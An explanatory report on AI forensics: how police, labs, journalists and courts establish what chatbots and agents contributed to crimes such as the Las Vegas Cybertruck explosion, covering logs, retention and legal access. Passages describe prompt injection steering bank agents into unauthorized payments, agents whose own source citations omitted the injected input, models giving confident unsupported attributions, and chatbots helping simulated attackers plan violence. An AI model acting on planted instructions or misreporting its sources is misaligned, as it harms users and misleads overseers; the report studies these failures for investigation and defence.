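# How investigators establish what AI contributed to attacks and crimes

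## What are investigators trying to establish?

Investigators try to find out what an AI system contributed to a harmful act, such as a shooting, bombing, fraud or computer network break-in, and what would have happened without the AI. They include police, AI companies, journalists, victims' lawyers, public officials and independent researchers, who often work on the same case with different evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls this field AI forensics, but much of the literature uses that name for a separate subject, the use of AI to sift ordinary digital evidence.

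A *model* is the trained program that turns a request into text, images or computer code, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a product that lets the public use a model. *Labs* are the companies that develop models and serve them to users, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A *prompt* is whatever a user types or uploads. Users mostly sign in through an *account*, which ties their prompts to details such as a name, an email address or a payment card. A *log* is the stored record of prompts and answers, with times and account details. A *safeguard* is any measure against misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, using software to flag suspicious conversations, having staff review them, or banning the account.

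### The Las Vegas explosion

On the morning of 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret on leave from his base in Germany, drove a rented Tesla Cybertruck loaded with fireworks and fuel to the entrance of the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself, and seconds later the truck exploded. The blast injured seven bystanders and did almost no damage to the hotel.

Six days later the Las Vegas police told reporters that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. He had asked how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without identifying himself, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025) adds questions about ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. KTNV's *Investigators*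 (2025), a local television station's report of the same news conference, says he wanted to buy a firearm anonymously instead of a phone.

Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of generative AI a "game changer". He said this was the first case he knew of on US soil in which "ChatGPT is utilized to help an individual build a particular device". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had "responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and had also warned against harmful or illegal activities. The company said it was helping the police.

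### Four claims

The sheriff and the company did not actually contradict each other. McMahill was saying that Livelsberger had gone to ChatGPT for help and had got it. OpenAI granted that ChatGPT had answered, and suggested that the answers added nothing he could not have found elsewhere. Both statements can be true, because "he used AI to plan the attack" packs together four claims that need different evidence:

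1. **Use:** the offender used an AI system.
2. **Output:** the system produced a particular thing, such as an answer, an image or a piece of code.
3. **Reliance:** the offender acted on it.
4. **Difference:** without it, the harm would have been less likely, smaller or later.

Evidence for one claim does not establish the next, because people ask chatbots for information they never receive, receive information they never act on, and act on information they would have learned anyway.

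The Las Vegas evidence of *use* is strong. The Black Vault's *Las Vegas Police Release Full Report on Cybertruck Explosion*, which summarizes the police department's 78-page review of November 2025, says the department's digital forensics lab extracted Livelsberger's chat history, internet searches and encrypted notes from one of two iPhones. Since the same phone held his private notes, there is little reason to think someone else typed the chats.

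Less is publicly known about ChatGPT's *output*. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* reported that some of the prompts had returned information crucial to the plan. But Tucker noted for CNN, in *Green Beret who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used AI*, that the authorities did not say what answers ChatGPT gave. The main public evidence about the answers is therefore OpenAI's statement, a one-sentence description by the company whose product was in question.

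For the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), a reporter put Livelsberger's 22 questions to ChatGPT and got detailed answers to 21 of them in under eight minutes. ChatGPT declined only a question about making sure that the material would go off. Livelsberger probably got answers to most of his questions too. But the test cannot show what those answers were, or whether ChatGPT refused him only that same question, because a chatbot may respond differently to the same words on another day, in the middle of another conversation, or after the company has changed the model.

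The evidence for *reliance* is circumstantial but better than one might expect. The Las Vegas Review-Journal dates the questions to the day before he collected the truck, which makes it 27 December. One was about Colorado's legal limit on buying a certain brand of exploding rifle target. KTNV reports that his journal and financial records show he bought what he believed was that brand on the 28th. The purchase therefore followed the question, as reliance would require. But his prompt already named the brand, so he had the idea before ChatGPT answered, and he could have learned at most what the law allowed. He also bought two firearms on the 27th, the same day he asked ChatGPT about guns, but neither outlet gives the time of the purchase or the prompts, so it is unclear which came first.

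Livelsberger asked ChatGPT about ignition, but the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which examined the wreck, could not confirm what had set off the blast. Without knowing that, investigators cannot tell whether he followed ChatGPT's advice on ignition.

Attackers can also rely on a chatbot in a way that leaves no record. A specialist in assessing threats of violence told Mother Jones that technical answers from a chatbot give some would-be attackers a feeling of power, which reinforces the plan. It is not known whether this happened to Livelsberger.

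The last claim, *difference*, is the one people usually care about, and the police released the least evidence for it. Experts interviewed by the Las Vegas Review-Journal gave different assessments. Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University saw nothing in the exchanges that Livelsberger could not have found elsewhere. David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University said the AI was faster than a search engine, which would have left Livelsberger to open the pages and find the facts himself. These views are compatible, and together they suggest that the AI saved him some hours when he had days to spare. Emma Pierson of the University of California, Berkeley, said it is bad in itself if OpenAI's models give out dangerous information when the company does not want them to. Her criticism is about safeguards, and it would hold even if the answers had changed nothing in Las Vegas.

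Two facts about Livelsberger weigh against AI having made a large difference. Soldiers on Special Forces teams like his train with explosives, and he had been logging his purchases since 21 December, almost a week before he put his questions to the AI. The only evidence for a large difference is Sheriff McMahill's phrase "game changer", which describes what he expected of AI in general as much as what it did in this case. The size of the blast doesn't settle the question either. According to Tucker, the ATF's Kenny Cooper told reporters that the material in the truck could have produced a significantly different explosion. Cooper counted whether Livelsberger had failed or had backed out among the "hypotheticals we can't get inside his head to answer".

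Whether AI made a difference depends on a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if the AI system had been unavailable or had not answered. In the experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read a fictional story in which a person and an AI system both contribute to the hacking of a bank account, then judged how likely the loss would have been without each contribution. The story stated who did what, but real investigators have to establish that first. They then still need some estimate of *uplift*, the increase in a person's ability to do harm compared with the next best means available, which they can't get from searching a phone.

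### Four roles

In Las Vegas the AI system was an *adviser*. It answered questions, and a person decided what to do with the answers. Reliance is hardest to prove in this role, because the system contributed only through that person's decisions.

An AI system can also be a *maker of content*. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media posts for an operation with invented personas, some posing as Chinese immigrants to the United States. Reliance is rarely in doubt in such cases, because the offender has published the content or sent it to a victim. The dispute is usually about output, meaning whether an AI system produced the text, voice or picture at all, and about whether the content persuaded or deceived anyone.

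The operators of the same accounts used ChatGPT to pull usernames out of text, reformat data for worksheets, and write code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. In that work ChatGPT was a *tool that executes steps*, because a person still chose each step and handed it over. The operators presumably gained speed and volume, so an investigator would want to know how many posts or accounts they could have managed by hand.

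Even the claim of use is hard to establish for an *agent*, a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and picks many of those steps itself. *FALC* (2026), a paper on AI forensics, observes that as systems grow more complex and autonomous, their output no longer relates directly to a specific instruction from the user. Before investigators can attribute a malicious action to a person, they have to establish what caused the system to take it. When an AI acts as an adviser, *FALC* expects investigators to ask more familiar questions about what the user did, how they interacted with the system and what they intended.

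AI may have several roles in one case, and its role can change partway through. Someone may ask for advice on a crime and later tell an agent to carry it out.

### Who investigates, and what they want to know

How much investigators can find out depends heavily on their access to the AI system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* sorts investigations by level of access rather than by type of AI system. White-box access lets investigators examine the model's inner workings, black-box access lets them send prompts and read the responses, and grey-box access lies in between.

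Police can seize phones, search homes and compel companies to hand over records. The Las Vegas investigators used 62 search warrants to collect evidence including phone data, bank records and surveillance video, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (2025). Police mainly want to identify the offender and any accomplices, and to know whether more danger is coming. Livelsberger was dead, and once investigators concluded that he had acted alone, they had no prosecution that required them to work out what difference ChatGPT had made. The recommendations the newspaper describes from their review concern staffing, communication, training and protective equipment. According to The Black Vault, the local inquiry had ended on 9 January 2025, when the Defense Department classified a document from Livelsberger's phone and federal authorities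 took over.

Labs employ threat intelligence teams to find and stop people misusing their models. These teams can compare activity across accounts in a way no outsider can, because, as Mother Jones reports, most of what people do with chatbots is visible only to the companies. But each lab's view is limited. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that offenders typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different companies' models at different points. Labs also largely can't see business customers' conversations, because their contracts prevent it. Labs want to catch misuse, but they also want to protect their reputation and legal position. A finding that a lab's model supplied only public information helps protect both, which is a reason to want the log itself rather than a description of it.

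Journalists look for stories the public should know about, and a chilling prompt makes a better story than a finding that the prompt changed nothing. They can't demand records, but they can ask the people who hold them. A Tallahassee television station got the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of the 2025 Florida State University shooting from a prosecutor's office, according to Mother Jones. Reporters can also repeat an offender's prompts, as the reporter in Las Vegas did.

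Civil litigants, usually victims or their families, can use the courts to obtain a company's internal documents as well as its logs. These can show what the company's staff knew, which police may never investigate. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that suits over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police about the shooter, which the company denies. Each side in a suit will present the evidence that suits it, since plaintiffs have a stronger case if the AI made a large difference and defendants have a stronger one if it made none.

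Coroners determine only the cause and manner of a death. In the Las Vegas case, the coroner found that Livelsberger died of a self-inflicted gunshot seconds before the explosion. ChatGPT's advice on explosives could therefore have contributed to the seven injuries and the damage, but not to his death.

Regulators and state attorneys general examine a company's conduct beyond a single case. They can demand documents and sue. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A month earlier, a group of states had sued OpenAI over issues ranging from harm to children to AI agents that hack, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports.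 These officials want to enforce the law, and many also stand for election. The allegations in their complaints still have to be proven.

Finally, outside evaluators test the chatbots themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate worked with CNN to pose as users planning violence on ten popular chatbots. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. The Center campaigns for stricter rules and its researchers wrote the scenarios, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. The result supports the charge that safeguards are weak across the industry, but it also makes it harder to show that a particular chatbot made a difference, because an offender whom one chatbot refused could probably have got help from another.

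## What traces does AI use leave, and how reliable are they?

All of these investigators depend on records. One conversation with a chatbot can leave records on the lab's servers, on the user's phone or computer, and with any company whose product sits between the two. An agent also leaves a log of the tools it used. These records mainly help establish whether someone used AI and what output it produced. They rarely establish whether the person relied on that output, and they can't establish whether it made a difference.

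Courts already see AI chat records used as evidence. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for tamper-evident chat records, cites *United States v. Rinderknecht*, a criminal case in which an affidavit used the defendant's ChatGPT queries as evidence of intent and of what the defendant knew afterwards. In two civil suits against chatbot companies, *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the plaintiffs submitted complete conversation records. None of these records came with technical proof that they were genuine. Their credibility rested on the seizure of a device, an assumption that the company's logs were intact, or a later admission.

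### The lab's servers

The lab's log is usually the best evidence of what the model produced, because it contains the actual responses and an offender can't easily alter it. But the log may be gone by the time investigators request it, depending on what the user deleted and how long the lab keeps conversations.

Outsiders have no independent way to check the log. Xing and colleagues point out that the companies alone control how they store and present the history, so one side of a dispute may hold records that the other can't test for completeness. When victims sue a lab, for example, the defendant holds the main evidence. An honest employee who exports the wrong part of a conversation can mislead a court as badly as a forger.

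An exported chat can miss part of the conversation, because each time a user edits an earlier prompt or asks for a new answer, a new branch starts. Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous question, and the user then edits the question and gets an answer. A copy of the final branch omits the refusal and a copy of the original branch omits the answer, although both copies are accurate word for word. Investigators therefore need every branch, with timestamps and the name of the model that produced each answer.

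### The user's phone or computer

A seized device often says more than the lab's log about who was typing, as Livelsberger's phone did.

Browser history can show that someone opened a chatbot's website at a certain time, but usually not what they typed. Some chatbot apps keep copies of conversations on the phone, while others fetch them from the server each time, so finding no chats on a phone is poor evidence that its owner never used a chatbot.

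Copies that users make themselves are even weaker evidence. Anyone can forge a screenshot or edit exported text, and a shared conversation link often leads to a page on the company's server whose content can change later. These copies are still useful as leads, because a screenshot with a date and some exact wording gives the company something to search for in its logs. If a log matches, investigators can rely on the log instead of the screenshot.

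However, an account doesn't by itself identify who used it, because families share logins, thieves use stolen ones, and anybody can sign up under a false name. Investigators therefore look for links to the suspect that don't depend on what the user told the lab. The network address may match the suspect's home connection, the account may be open on a phone that only the suspect could unlock, or the chats may mention something that few other people knew. These links need to be independent of one another. If a thief set up both the email address and the payment card, the two matching details count as only one piece of evidence.

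### Services that call a lab's model

Many chatbots and writing tools are made by companies that have no model of their own, so the software sends the user's text to an AI lab's model and displays the reply. The lab's log lists the company as the customer and may identify the user only by a code, or not at all. The company knows who the user is but may not have kept the reply. To connect a person to an output, investigators have to match the two sets of records by time or request number. If they match by time and a clock is wrong, they can attribute a prompt to the wrong person.

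Services that pass a user's text to a lab's model may also change it. They commonly add their own instructions before the user's words, and some filter the reply. The lab's log can therefore contain sentences the suspect never wrote and an answer that differs from the one the suspect saw. The text the service displayed on the screen is a better record for judging whether the suspect relied on the answer.

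### Models that run on the user's own computer

Some models are free to download, and a user can run them without any lab's servers. No company, including the model's developer, then has an account or chat records that investigators could obtain with a warrant, and no company can notice the misuse. Investigators have to rely on what they find on the user's device.

In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) examined what investigators could recover from devices that run AI models locally, using three popular programs: Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp. Murtuza installed each one on clean Windows and Linux test machines, copied the disks before and after, and captured the machines' working memory during chats. In the main experiment, Murtuza entered ten scripted prompts, some containing unique keywords, shut the machine down normally and searched the disk.

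Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and all ten answers from LM Studio, along with their times and the name of the model. LM Studio also keeps text from documents that users attach, and this text may survive after the user deletes the originals. Ollama's history file contained every prompt typed directly into the program, but no answers and no prompts sent by other software. An investigator with only that file could show what a suspect asked for but not what the model supplied.

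llama.cpp left the least. A prompt survived only if the user had typed it as part of the command that started the program, because the operating system keeps its own history of commands. From ordinary back-and-forth chat, Murtuza recovered nothing on disk. The text did exist in working memory, which empties when the computer shuts down, so police who switch off a running machine may destroy the only copy.

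These are best-case results. The machines were new, the script was short, and Murtuza assumed a suspect who doesn't encrypt the disk or shred files. The software versions date from August 2025, and programs like these change where they store files between versions.

The model file records the model's design and size, which helps an examiner judge whether that model could have written a particular text. It can't show that this copy of the model did, because anyone else may have downloaded the same file. Murtuza also suggests that a suspect's choice of program may indicate technical skill and an awareness of forensics. That inference seems risky, because llama.cpp is the engine inside the other two programs and many people have ordinary reasons to use it directly.

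### What an agent did, and what it cited

An agent's tool log lists each action, what the agent submitted and what came back. It can prove that an agent sent money to a certain account, but it may not show where the agent got the account number, and responsibility can depend on that. If the number came from the user's request, suspicion falls on the user. The number could also have come from prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in documents that an agent will read while working for somebody else. When those instructions were planted in an email, suspicion falls on whoever wrote it.

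*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether saved records can support conclusions of this kind. The researchers used runs in which agents worked for a simulated bank. Before each action, the agent had to write a short explanation and list the labels of the inputs it was relying on, such as "in-3". The researchers chose 64 actions and picked one value in each, such as the recipient of a payment. They then gave parts of the record to two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked them three questions about the value.

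In one case, an agent opened a bill that contained a recipient's account number, then sent money to that account and cited the label "in-3" as its source. An investigator has the tool log and the agent's explanation, but not the user's original request. To tie "in-3" to the bill, the investigator also needs a table that matches each label to a preserved record.

| Question | Without the table | With the table |
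|---|---|---|
| Did the number appear in the user's request? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did it appear in an earlier record? | Yes, in the bill | Yes, in the bill |
| Did the agent cite the bill? | Unknown | Yes |

Without the table, an investigator could only guess that "in-3" means the bill. That guess would be right in this case. But if the agent had also read an attacker's email containing the same number, the label could mean either the bill or the email, and the investigator could not tell which from the surviving record.

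In set notation, let H be the set of earlier records that contain the value, B the set of labels the agent cited, and m the table that maps each label to a record. The cited sources of the value are then H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B}, the records that contain the value and that the agent cited. Without m, nobody can determine this set unless the agent cited nothing or no earlier record contains the value, so in 28 of the 64 cases the only justified answer without the table was "can't tell".

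The models seldom gave it. Sonnet correctly found the earlier records containing the value in all 64 cases, but in 26 of the 28 it also named a cited source that it had no means of identifying. Twenty-two of those 26 answers matched the complete record. A test that scored only accuracy would have counted those 22 as successes, but an investigator would have had no way to tell these lucky guesses from the four mistakes. Luna made 21 unsupported claims in the same 28 cases, 12 of which were right.

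In 11 cases both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer, so asking a second model would not have solved the problem. Adding the table helped much more. Sonnet then gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. A program that only matched text and looked up labels made no errors with or without the table, because it reported "can't tell" whenever the link was missing.

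The experiment covers one simulated bank, and the researchers removed the tables themselves, so it doesn't show how often real logs lack them. The researchers also didn't test human investigators. But whatever the percentages, a finding can be true and still have no support in the evidence. The remedy is to save the links between labels and records while the agent is running, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later.

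### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

A chatbot's or agent's explanation of why it did something is also generated text, and it may be plausible without describing what produced the earlier output. A chatbot in a new conversation may not have access to the old one.

Yun and colleagues stress that even a complete citation table shows only which source an agent named, not what caused it to act. In a separate batch of 54 runs with planted instructions, they counted four in which the agent took an unauthorized action. In all four, the agent's list of sources for the first such action omitted the input that carried the planted text, which is what an investigator would most want to know about. Two of the agents had cited that input earlier. Four runs of one model on one task are very little evidence.

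The agents' explanations also didn't help with the simpler job of finding where a value had appeared. Luna was right in 60 of 64 cases with the tool log alone, and in 55 with the explanations added. Sonnet's number of correct answers fell from 64 to 63. These drops are too small to show that the explanations did harm, but the results give no reason to prefer an agent's explanation to its tool log.

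### Why the same prompt may get another answer

When the original answer is missing, investigators can enter the prompt again, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal's reporter did, but the new answer may differ. A model builds its answer from small pieces of text, usually choosing each one with some randomness, and a different choice early on can change the rest of the answer. Developers can reduce the randomness, but Yun and colleagues caution that even the lowest setting and a fixed seed (the number that starts the random choices) don't guarantee the same output from a model on a company's servers.

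The model may also have changed, since labs sometimes update their products without changing the name. The typed prompt is only part of what the model receives. Its answer also depends on earlier messages in the conversation, the company's hidden instructions and, in products with a memory feature, notes from previous chats. Even LM Studio, which keeps good records, adds text around the user's words before passing them to the model. Murtuza found that the saved chat may differ from this final version, which the program doesn't keep unless the user has arranged to save it.

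Investigators who rerun a prompt can show only that a product can give a certain answer or, with many repetitions, how often it does. A lab that still has the original model and the full context can reproduce the original exchange much more closely.

### Getting a chat log into court

Before a jury can rely on a log, someone has to show that it is what it appears to be. Part of the proof is the *chain of custody*, a record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it. Examiners also compute a *hash* of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. A matching hash at trial shows that nobody has changed the file since the examiner first computed the hash, but not whether the suspect doctored it before the seizure.

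*Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) describes how judges in US federal courts screen disputed exhibits and juries decide whether the admitted ones are genuine. The standard for admission is low. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party says it is, and testimony from a witness with knowledge is usually enough. Showing that fakes are easy to make does little to challenge an exhibit. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) cites a 2019 appeals ruling that a trial judge had properly excluded a defendant's demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message, because the defense had not connected it to the messages in the case.

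Proposed Rule 707 is the best-known attempt to write a rule for AI evidence. It would apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The public comment period ended in February 2026, and many commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May the advisory committee rewrote the rule but declined to advance it, and in June its parent committee sent it back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the rule was more than three years away from taking effect at the earliest. It may never take effect, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

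Even if Rule 707 took effect, it probably wouldn't apply to most chat logs. The redraft covers AI output that would count as expert testimony if a human gave it. A prosecutor who offers a log of questions about explosives wants to prove that the defendant asked them and that the chatbot replied, not that the reply was correct. The log is therefore a record of events, and the dispute is about whether it is genuine.

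Things are different when someone offers an AI system's conclusion as true. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin warns, in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no federal rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. An AI-written reconstruction of an agent's log would raise the same problem, and Sonnet's 26 unsupported claims suggest that the reliability test would be needed there.

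A separate draft, Rule 901(c), is more relevant to forged transcripts. Someone who claims that generative AI fabricated an exhibit would first have to produce evidence of it. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic. The committee's reporter has suggested warning signs, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). All of these could expose a fake chat export. But the draft covers only fabrications made with generative AI, so a transcript altered by hand would still have to meet only the ordinary, low standard for authentication.

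The committee has not adopted this draft either, partly because judges report few disputes. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in January 2026, fifteen said that a party had challenged a photo, video or recording as a deepfake. Brinsa notes that the survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. Canada is relying on existing law for now. The Canadian Judicial Council advises judges to use familiar tools such as chain of custody and cross-examination, and not to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*).

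### Transcripts that reveal tampering

Labs could make their logs easier to trust. In the system that Xing and colleagues propose, the software hashes each prompt and answer together with the hash of the previous exchange, so if someone changed an old exchange, the later hashes would no longer match. An edited prompt or a retry starts a new branch and leaves the old one in place. The software then combines the hashes of all branches and conversations into a single value for the account, which the user's device and the lab's server both sign.

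After that, neither side can change the history undetected, because the result would no longer match the signed value. A deleted conversation leaves a marker with its old fingerprint. The user's devices also compare signed values to catch a server that shows them different histories. Someone who shares an excerpt can have both parties sign it, so that the recipient doesn't have to trust the lab's website. In a prototype, the cryptographic work took at most a few milliseconds per operation, and the security data added 0.9 percent to the size of a record with 21 kilobytes of text.

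The signatures would not prove who was typing. The software derives the user's signing key from the password and another secret, so anyone who obtained both could sign as the account holder. The signatures also would not prove that an answer was correct, or that the user read it and acted on it. A deletion marker shows that a conversation existed, but nobody can recover the words from a fingerprint. The scheme also depends on labs choosing to adopt it, and it offers little for models that run on a suspect's own computer, because no second party is there to sign.

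## How long are conversations kept, and who can obtain them?

Anyone who wants to hide a chatbot conversation can delete it in seconds, and the lab normally deletes its own copy within 30 days. Police often don't learn that an offender used AI until after the harm, sometimes weeks after, so they may have only days to stop the lab from deleting its copy.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation as long as it stays in the user's account. When the user deletes it, it disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, may remain on the servers for up to 30 days. ChatGPT can save uploaded files separately, so deleting a conversation about a building may not delete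 the floor plan uploaded to it.

OpenAI makes exceptions to the 30 days for security and legal obligations, but the page gives no time limit for them. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven, according to the July 2026 version of its *How long do you store my data?* An investigator who arrived in the fourth year might therefore learn that the systems had flagged a chat, but could not read it. If the user allows it, Anthropic may also keep chats for up to five years for training, but without the details that identify the user, so those copies would do little to show that a suspect wrote something.

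Business customers have different terms. Many reach a model through an *API*, a connection that lets their own software send it requests. Both labs normally delete API requests and answers after 30 days, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* Some customers have a *zero data retention* agreement, under which the lab doesn't store the text after the model answers.

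| Conversation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat on a personal account | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it |
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 more days | Up to 30 more days |
| Temporary or "incognito" chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days (business products) |
| API request | 30 days | 30 days |
| API request with zero data retention | Not stored | Not stored |
| Chat flagged as misuse | May be longer, no limit given | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |

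Police also have to ask the right company. Some businesses use Anthropic's models through Amazon or Google. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud provider handles the data for some of these services instead of Anthropic. A warrant served on Anthropic might then produce nothing, even though the records exist elsewhere.

### How evidence disappears

Suppose a man plans an attack with ChatGPT, partly in a temporary chat and partly in an ordinary chat that he deletes the day before the attack.

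| Date | Event | What OpenAI may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | He asks questions in a temporary chat | Both chats |
| 19 March | He deletes the ordinary chat | Both chats |
| 20 March | He carries out the attack | Both chats |
| 31 March | The temporary chat reaches 30 days | The deleted chat |
| 6 April | Police unlock his phone and find the ChatGPT app | The deleted chat |
| 7 April | Police ask OpenAI to preserve his data | The deleted chat, now on hold |
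| 18 April | The deleted chat would have reached 30 days | The deleted chat, still on hold |

The police in this example lose the temporary chat before they know that he used ChatGPT. If OpenAI takes the full 30 days to delete the other chat, they save it with eleven days to spare. They would have lost that one too if the phone had stayed locked for two more weeks.

In the Las Vegas case, police told reporters about Livelsberger's questions eleven days after he asked them, soon enough that OpenAI might still have held a copy even if he had deleted the chat at once. Deletion is more of a problem in cases of fraud and network intrusion, because victims may take months to notice the crime. It can also hurt an innocent suspect, who may need the full conversation to show that an alarming question was for a novel they were writing.

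### How police obtain data from OpenAI

OpenAI's (2026) policy, in effect since 1 January, sets out how government agencies can request records. An officer must first establish which OpenAI company serves the suspect. The US company serves most users, and an Irish one serves residents of Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The request must specify the records and the period, and include enough information to identify the account unambiguously. Police who only suspect that someone used ChatGPT may therefore need to get an email address from another source first.

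The legal document investigators need depends on the kind of data. *Non-content data* are account details such as a name, an email address or payment records. US authorities can get them with a subpoena, which prosecutors can usually issue without showing a judge any evidence of a crime. *Content* means the text and files that the user sent or received. OpenAI requires a search warrant or its equivalent to release content, and a US judge will issue a warrant only if there is probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime. OpenAI hands over only the data that the document specifies, so a warrant covering only March won't produce a conversation from February.

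Because a warrant takes time, police can first send a *preservation request*, which asks the company to keep existing records while they seek authority to read them. OpenAI will hold the data for 90 days and extend that once, for another 90. If the police in the example had sent a request on 7 April, they would have had until 4 October at the latest to obtain a warrant.

In an emergency, OpenAI may disclose data without a subpoena or warrant if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. The officer requesting the data must explain why there is no time for the normal procedure and how the data would help avert the danger. After an attack, this exception applies only if there is a threat of further violence, for example from an accomplice who is still at large.

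Police outside the United States face a less certain process. OpenAI's US company may accept a foreign order if the order would bind a company in the issuing country and if disclosure is consistent with US law, international human rights norms and OpenAI's policies. Otherwise the foreign government has to ask US authorities to obtain the data, often under a mutual legal assistance treaty. Such requests can take many months, so 180 days of preservation may not be enough. OpenAI's Irish company requires an order authorized by an Irish judge, and police from other countries mostly have to go through the Irish authorities.

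OpenAI tells users about a government demand before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency in which a warning could put someone in danger. Investigators who don't want to alert a suspect will usually need a court order that forbids OpenAI to notify the user. OpenAI notifies the user once any such ban expires.

The figures for July to December 2025, which OpenAI published in a separate report, are small for a product with hundreds of millions of users:

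| Type of request | Received | Led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI disclosed something in response to 83 percent of the content requests and 65 percent of the non-content requests. The report doesn't explain why the rest produced nothing. Some requests may have been legally defective or aimed at the wrong account, and in other cases the data may already have been gone. The number of those cases would be the most useful to know. OpenAI disclosed data in one of ten emergency requests, which could mean that the company is strict or that the requests were weak. The table omits national security demands because the US government lets companies report them only in ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249.

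TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in that half-year, more than four times as many as a year earlier. That figure matches only the table's content row, so it excludes the 307 accounts for which OpenAI disclosed names, payment records and similar data. Even the full table understates how often police read chats, because they can often find them on a suspect's phone without asking OpenAI.

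### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

Police requests normally concern one suspect at a time, but the largest court fight over retention affected most ChatGPT users. It arose from a copyright suit against OpenAI by The New York Times and other news publishers, who wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how people used it to produce text that allegedly infringes their copyright. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted and refused days later to reconsider, as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) recounts.

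The order overrode the 30-day rule by requiring OpenAI to keep deleted chats from free and paid personal accounts, its Team plan for businesses and the ordinary API. Enterprise and education customers were exempt, and OpenAI had no chats to preserve for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI called the order an overreach that broke its privacy commitments to users, but Judge Sidney Stein left it in place in June.

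OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October the company said it was still storing some data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it. Only a small legal and security team had access, and OpenAI said it could use the data only to meet legal obligations. A chat deleted in the summer of 2025 may therefore have stayed in storage well beyond 30 days.

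By then the parties were arguing about who could read the logs. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. According to Law360 (2025), she found that OpenAI had not shown why removing those details, together with the existing court orders, would fail to protect its users. OpenAI replied in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that a disclosure this large violated the rule that demands for evidence must be proportionate to the case. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* quotes a filing in which the company also complained that its users had no stake in the suit and no chance to object.

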